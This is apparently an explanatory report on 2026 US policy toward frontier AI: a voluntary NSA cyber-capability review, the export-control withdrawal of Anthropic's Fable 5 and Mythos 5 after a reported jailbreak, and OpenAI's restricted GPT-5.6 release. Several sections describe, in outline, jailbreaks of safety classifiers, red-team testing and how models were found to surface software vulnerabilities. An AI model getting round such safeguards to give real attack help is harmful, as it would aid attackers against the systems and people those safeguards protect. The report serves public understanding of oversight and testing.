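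Grammatically, "the determination" in the order refers to the choice of threshold. Most readers think it also covers the decision on each model, since the order assigns that decision to nobody else. Jessica Tillipman, who writes on government contracts, reads it this way in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company cannot insist on seeing the assessment of its own model.

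Clause 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. Under the framework's first part, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is over the threshold. As Tillipman points out, the NSA doesn't have to wait for a request. It could certainly assess a model that anyone can buy, but the order gives it no right to obtain an unreleased one.

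The second part lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The order does not specify what officials should do in that time. Ball asked what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. Officials told WIRED that the purpose was to find and fix vulnerabilities before the model came out, which would make other people's software safer without changing the model.

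The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations chosen to get it before the public. The word "other" implies that the government is one of these partners. Many reports simplified the timing. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* both described tests up to 30 days before release to the public.

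The difference could be months for a company planning a launch. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the wording could also exclude outside testers (the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and the security teams at Google and Microsoft) until the government's turn is over.

Under the last part of clause 3(b), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no limit on how long they can have a model before others get it. A software company with early access can build products on a model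 before its rivals do. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that this might create a tiered market.

Clause 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" such a regime, but the clause only limits how officials can interpret section 3 and leaves their powers under other laws intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Section 3 could hardly have created a licensing requirement anyway. The order cites no statute that would support one, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the courts would have blocked the attempt immediately.

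### An imagined model in the review

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 October, and the model turns out to be over the threshold. The order sets a time limit for only one of the stages that follow. The other dates in the table are guesses for a quick review and a slow one.

| Step | Quick review | Slow review | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer asks whether the model is covered | 1 September, during training | 1 October | None |
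| NSA director decides that it is | 1 October | 22 October | None |
| Government's access period ends | 31 October | 21 November | 30 days |
| Chosen partners get the model | 31 October | 5 December | None |
| Public gets the model | 14 November | 3 February | None |

The quick review takes 44 days from the end of training and the slow one takes 125, and the order allows both. In the quick case, the government's 30 days might add almost no delay, because the company could run its own final tests in the same month. This is how Sacks expected the review to work. In the slow case, 95 of the 125 days fall in stages with no time limit. Chilson criticised the lack of firm deadlines for two of these stages, deciding whether a model is covered and getting the government's views on partners.

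Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days in their release plans. A cautious company would allow for more. A company could also leave the review on any of these dates and publish the model without penalty under the order.

### What the order leaves open

The biggest gap is the threshold. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted in July in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The definition comes from the classified process, so a company may train a model without knowing whether it will qualify. Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, as Ball pointed out, so even a company that learned the threshold might be unable to tell the researchers training the model. Sacks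 said the review would apply only to a large jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not to a step like the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but the order's text contains no such limit.

Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend than keeping the threshold and the results secret. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested that the NSA build a private test and let anyone submit a model to it. Developers would learn their scores without seeing the questions.

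Choosing the threshold is difficult. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-author, notes that a model may look unremarkable on its own but become a potent cyber tool once someone connects it to other software and live networks. A narrow definition would miss such cases, while a broad one would create more work than the few people who can do the testing could handle.

The order also has no provision for a review that finds a model dangerous. The day before the cancelled signing, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the draft postponed this question. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* noted that the signed version does not answer it either. If officials find on day 20 that a model is dangerous, they can warn the company, ask for more time or ask it to limit the model to trusted partners, but the order allows the company to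 refuse.

A company that thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model has no appeal. The order does not set up an internal appeal, and under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Agencies have to carry out the order with existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would get and who would do the technical work. It raised the same problem about the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a joint effort with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The White House announced it under the name GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, twelve days after it was due, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

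The review covers only the danger of cyberattacks. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. Mowshowitz adds that the review does not address the theft of a model's weights or the risks from a company's internal use of a model before release.

Starting with cyber makes sense. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that whether a model can exploit a software flaw is fairly objective and much less contested than whether it could help build a bioweapon. The contrast between CAISI's browser and biology tests of GLM-5.2 supports this. But the order includes no plan for adding other risks later.

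The Congressional Research Service also said the review could miss a dangerous model even in the field it covers if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Wide participation would carry a different risk, because federal systems would hold sensitive details of many models along with data on cyber threats, and would become a target. Companies that join may face more probing questions about how they built and trained a model and how it performed in red-team tests. The Service left it to Congress to consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require testing by law.

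### The case for a voluntary start

Supporters think even a voluntary review could do some good. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to open a "window of opportunity" in which defenders get the strongest models first and repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. Nguyen argues that the government cannot assess models it cannot see, and that it has no established methods for testing systems whose abilities change with every update. Officials and companies would have to develop those methods together.

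Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without the order, officials would still intervene, but through private channels and on terms that change from case to case. They add that after a serious AI-assisted attack, officials would improvise under great pressure. The White House's handling of Mythos in the spring supports their argument.

The benefit may be short-lived, as Ferren concedes. Finding flaws is often the easy part of defence, and many school districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes. Other models may also soon match those the trusted partners have. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* raises the more basic objection that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer who does not want to be bound. A reckless company can stay out, and so can one controlled by a foreign adversary. This was not yet a problem among the leading American companies. OpenAI said within days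 that it would comply, and Anthropic and Microsoft welcomed the order.

### Pressure to take part

Tillipman thinks the companies agreed so readily partly because the government is their customer. The major frontier developers all sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. An agency that buys AI generally cannot test a frontier model's cyber abilities itself, so it will rely on a central assessment. The agency might begin by giving bidders credit for having gone through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. Contractors would then pass the condition on to their suppliers, including developers with no federal contract of their own. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, similarly began as guidance, became a practical necessity and was then written into statute.

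The companies had also seen what could happen to a developer that quarreled with the government. After its contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic faced both the supply-chain designation and an order that stopped the whole government from using its technology. A court had temporarily blocked both by late June, but Tillipman argues that the other developers had already learned the risks of such a dispute.

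Critics with very different politics expect the review to become compulsory. Mowshowitz, who on balance preferred the order to nothing, calls it a licensing requirement in effect, because no leading developer would dare refuse. Kristian Stout, who praised the order's voluntary approach, warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a classified review could "grow teeth later", for example if a future administration used it to pressure developers over lawful content. By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) was arguing that the review had already become compulsory in practice, based largely on the action against Anthropic's models.

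That action is strong evidence that officials were willing to use force, but the power they used predates the order and does not depend on it. Tillipman's argument is more specific to the review, but it is a forecast and includes no example of a contract that already requires participation. Pressure from a customer also differs from a licence because a developer willing to lose federal business could still sell its model to everyone else.

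### The memorandum on national security AI

Three days after the order, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets out how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. They are to get the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, and the systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

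As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, for purposes that include testing.

The memorandum also expands the NSA's part in testing. Its AI Security Center is to help form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. These may involve joint red-team exercises, shared threat intelligence and help vetting staff. The NSA director and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to send two White House officials standard methods for testing national security AI, which the officials would review before any publication.

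Under the order, the NSA judges how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack, while under the memorandum, the government checks whether a system is secure and dependable enough for its own staff to use. The memorandum does not mention covered frontier models, so a company would not breach it just by declining the voluntary review. But the company would be turning down the agency that helps write the tests for its defence work, and officials have orders to drop suppliers that repeatedly depart from the president's AI policies.

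## The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, his administration made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from the market. The order gave officials no power to do this. They used export-control law, which the government had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

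### Testing and launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the defensive programme it had started in April with Mythos Preview. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had small AI systems called classifiers that screened for offensive hacking, risky biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by questioning it on a large scale. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions never used this fallback.

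Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. A user who tricks a classifier may only get an answer to one of these requests, so not every successful jailbreak is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not say how many of those hours were the US government's. It had warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that people would find narrow jailbreaks.

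Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the government consented to the release. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the launch date several times and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later Anthropic was claiming explicit approval, while administration officials complained that it had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The officials' complaint is hard to assess because the order's review was voluntary and the agencies had until August to design it. On 9 June, Anthropic had no procedure to follow, and officials had no formal way to approve or reject the release.

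### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Some weeks before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off access quickly when the government asked. But the episode damaged trust, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 launched, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

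The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards while stress-testing the model, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

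Accounts of Friday differ. Officials say they tried to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and one told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A source on Anthropic's side said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. Officials took this as a refusal to deal with the problem, but the source denied that Anthropic had refused.

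At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called back when he realised that the letter would in effect take the models offline, and Lutnick said that was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

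### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's export-control arm, BIS, does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, exporters check BIS's published list of controlled items to see whether they need a licence. No such restriction had applied to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

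In an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

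Lutnick cited two main powers in his letter to Anthropic, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the regulations allow BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence use of the models in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave Anthropic no technical evidence.

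The letter's restriction also applied inside the United States, through the deemed-export rule. This rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to a visiting Chinese engineer, for example, the law counts that as exporting them to China. Lutnick's letter treated the use of a model the same way. Anthropic would need a licence before a French citizen could send Fable 5 a question, whether from Paris or from an office in Ohio. The restriction did not cover American citizens and permanent residents.

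Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter took effect immediately. Many businesses had built Fable 5 into their own software, so a request might come from a customer's foreign employee whom Anthropic knew nothing about. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but the companies and agencies that used it also employed foreigners, as did Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to turn both models off for everyone.

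Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, so the people who lost access because of the letter were mainly Americans, citizens of allied countries, and foreigners living in the United States.

### Questions that no court settled

Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce could do this. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The answer depends largely on what Commerce was controlling.

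The case is strongest for a model's weights, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But Anthropic's weights stay on its own servers, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

To apply export controls to ordinary users, Commerce had to treat questions and answers sent over the internet as a release of the model's technology. BIS had taken the opposite position on cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. In a 2016 rule, it also explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In January 2026, the House of Representatives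 had passed a bill called the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets a rival copy what a model can do, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the regulations exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

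Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. This theory would cover working attack code far better than a recipe or a legal memo. Because the letter required a licence for the models as a whole, the theory would support such a broad ban only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

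Another weakness was that the letter covered every foreign national, while the section on military intelligence applies to a defined group of countries. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely distributed, and a court might have had to consider free speech, since earlier decisions had protected published computer code. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's rules on consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether it had held every developer's models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)).

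Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered the members at a House hearing in July. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that is-informed letters did not require such review, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer fits how BIS normally uses these letters, but it does not address the Act's section on emerging technologies, which Lutnick had also cited and on which the members had based their question.

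Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had decided whether using a model is an export, so BIS kept a power it had used once without having to defend it in court. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

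### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks made the government's case publicly. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that when officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied on 12 June that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and broadly agreed. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

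Anthropic's first statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company disclosed this later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials worried about cyberattacks would care more about that code than about a list of bugs.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report from other models after the shutdown. Anthropic obviously had an interest in the outcome, but the government or Amazon could easily have checked its claim. The tests are less informative about what the jailbreak might have done against a harder target, where Fable 5's greater ability would have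 mattered. Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking abilities unique to Mythos-class models.

Many security professionals sided with the company. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, published on Sunday 14 June. It had about 80 signatures at first and nearly 150 by that Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers argued that the jailbreak had only enabled a review of code for security flaws, which they did not consider an offensive ability, and that removing the best defensive tools would help America's adversaries. SC Media reported that they called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

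That last claim goes too far, at least for exploitation. In CAISI's browser test, even the older Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the signers could still be right about the jailbreak, because Amazon's method had reached only a small part of what the model could do.

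At a Senate hearing on 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner made a more alarming claim about Mythos. He said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. A US official later confirmed part of the claim to the Associated Press, whose story SecurityWeek carried as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run an authorised test through Project Glasswing, and the model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official cautioned that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

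Mythos is therefore confirmed to have found flaws in some classified systems, but there is no public confirmation that it broke into nearly all of them. Even the confirmed finding helps explain why officials were so anxious about anything that might unlock Mythos. It is not evidence of how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which was the issue on 12 June.

Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. A US official also told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. If those tests took place before the letter, the testers had about a day after Jassy's call, which is enough time to reproduce a known jailbreak but hardly enough to compare the results carefully with those from other companies'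 models.

### The talks and the return of the models

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. The Commerce Department led the technical talks, which also included CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, but a source told Axios that he never stepped aside.

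The talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By Thursday 18 June, the two sides were working on the more practical problem of how to judge which future jailbreaks posed a serious danger.

Meanwhile, Anthropic tried to show that it had already solved the immediate problem. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The lack of detail matters because an attacker could keep trying until a request got through. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during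 ordinary coding and debugging.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because it means CAISI's experts thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when Lutnick forced it off the market. But the experts had also asked for improvements, which suggests that they took the jailbreak seriously.

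Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned five days before Fable 5, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. In a letter to Brown on Friday 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for more than 100 American institutions named in an annex, and for the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quoted him as having determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He did not mention Fable 5.

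On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before it could give Mythos 5 to its remaining Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### The terms

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter contained no criteria for bringing it back and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also did nothing for customers, who had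 lost a product they depended on and had no part in the talks.

Anthropic published a more detailed list of promises. It would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and would assign staff to help the testers. It would promptly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It would also set aside computing power for government research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Much of this resembles the review in the executive order, but Anthropic now faced a specific penalty if officials decided it had not cooperated.

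The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

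On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion, because much weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this would have given both sides something definite to argue about on 12 June, but someone still has to assign the scores. The developer knows the most about its model but wants to keep it on sale, and the draft has no rule for when the developer and the government disagree.

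### Security or punishment

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, because it had tried to before. In February the Pentagon wanted a contract that would let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, and did so on 3 March, according to Gulf Times.

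The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. No American business had received it before. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported that Anthropic sued within a week and accused the government of retaliating against it for its views on AI safety. The government's own behaviour cast doubt on the label. In April the NSA was using Mythos while government lawyers argued in court that the company's tools threatened national security, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

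Several facts are consistent with the suspicion that the June letter continued the administration's earlier hostility toward Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of scaring people to get rules that suited it. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. One administration official told Axios, "They screwed us", which suggests a grievance more than a technical concern.

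There is also a good case that officials acted out of sincere fear. Mythos had worried them since April, and they had just learned that it had found flaws in classified systems and had been released to a company they distrusted. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors. An official said that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model too. One of the two readings in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, is that when a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. A White House official said that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

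Some critics thought that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a company which describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). He has a point, but it would be a poor lesson for developers to draw, because it rewards those who keep quiet about what their models can do. Two days before the letter, Amodei had also called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but through a process with safeguards against favouritism.

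Most likely the fear was real and hostility toward the company affected how officials acted on it. A Mythos from any company would probably have alarmed them, but it seems less likely that they would have given a company they trusted only 90 minutes and no details. By September the hostility had faded. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that the administration now trusted Anthropic, and he cited the company's obedience rather than the safety of its models: "They've done what we asked."

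### The reaction abroad

Allied governments and companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and they lost access overnight along with everyone else. On its face, the letter also covered the British institute that had helped test Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would stop Britain from using America's best models.

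Just Security noted that the government's decision to make Anthropic cut off America's allies contradicted the national security memorandum Trump had issued a week earlier. The memorandum was meant to stop companies from cutting off the American military.

The subject came up at the G7 summit in France the next week. Amodei sat beside President Emmanuel Macron at a round table on 17 June and urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules, while Trump sat with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Allies called for cooperation on safety standards. But when Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only American institutions were on the list, and European officials expressed frustration at having to wait for decisions in Washington.

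Kahn's *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (2026) argued that lifting the controls could not undo the damage, because customers had learned that it was risky to rely on an American frontier model for anything essential without a fallback. This view was especially common in Europe, but more American companies had also begun to talk about models that they could download and run themselves. A letter to the developer could not shut off such models, the most capable of which came from China.

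## The staged release of GPT-5.6 and why companies held models back

On 25 June 2026, with Fable 5 still off the market, news broke that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and for 13 days only about 20 government-approved companies could use the model. This time officials made a request instead of issuing an order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

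### From briefings to a list of approved companies

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs half as much; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI had been showing them to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The briefings therefore began about two weeks before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer individually or limit the number to about 20.

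The request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, while the administration was still building the testing framework that the June executive order required. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability, and that they now did this with models of that calibre. CNN, in a report reposted by Hiru News, cited a source who said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

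Altman told his staff about the preview that day and sent them a memo the next day. According to The Information, which broke the story, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". He also told them that going along with the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

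OpenAI's public wording was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published with the preview on Friday 26 June, said only that OpenAI had shared its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent in names and the government gave feedback on them. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees.

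*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI did not disclose which companies took part in the preview or what kind of work they did. This makes the preview hard to judge. Banks and software makers could have used the 13 days to repair their systems, but the public gained much less if the companies were mainly OpenAI's best customers. OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week, but accounts of the July launch still put the number at about 20.

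### Testing during the preview

Axios reported that CAISI did the government's testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Altman told CNBC that Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross also took part. Quartz (2026) reported that he described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

OpenAI also kept testing. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about a month. Human testers were to keep attacking the safeguards for two more weeks. The company also wanted to learn from the preview how often its filters interfered with legitimate work.

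Those filters check each answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the output while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer.

By the public launch on 9 July, Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Some of what they blocked was harmless, so users could retry a request on a weaker model. CAISI keeps its reviews of American models private, so outsiders cannot tell how strict OpenAI would have made the safeguards without the government's findings.

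OpenAI's results also raise the question of whether the restriction had to cover all three models. The table shows the percentages OpenAI published at launch for its four cyber tests. It includes GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, for comparison.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser | 73.5 | 52.9 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym: turning real flaws into attacks | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
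| SEC-Bench Pro: demonstrating flaws in complex software | 71.2 | 57.7 | 48.9 | 45.8 |
| Hacking puzzles | 96.7 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 88.1 |

In OpenAI's tests, Sol scored almost as high on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which scored 74.2%. This supports the claim that Sol was "Mythos-like". (OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are higher than CAISI's, presumably because OpenAI and CAISI used different settings.) But Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests, and the public had to wait as long for Luna as for Sol.

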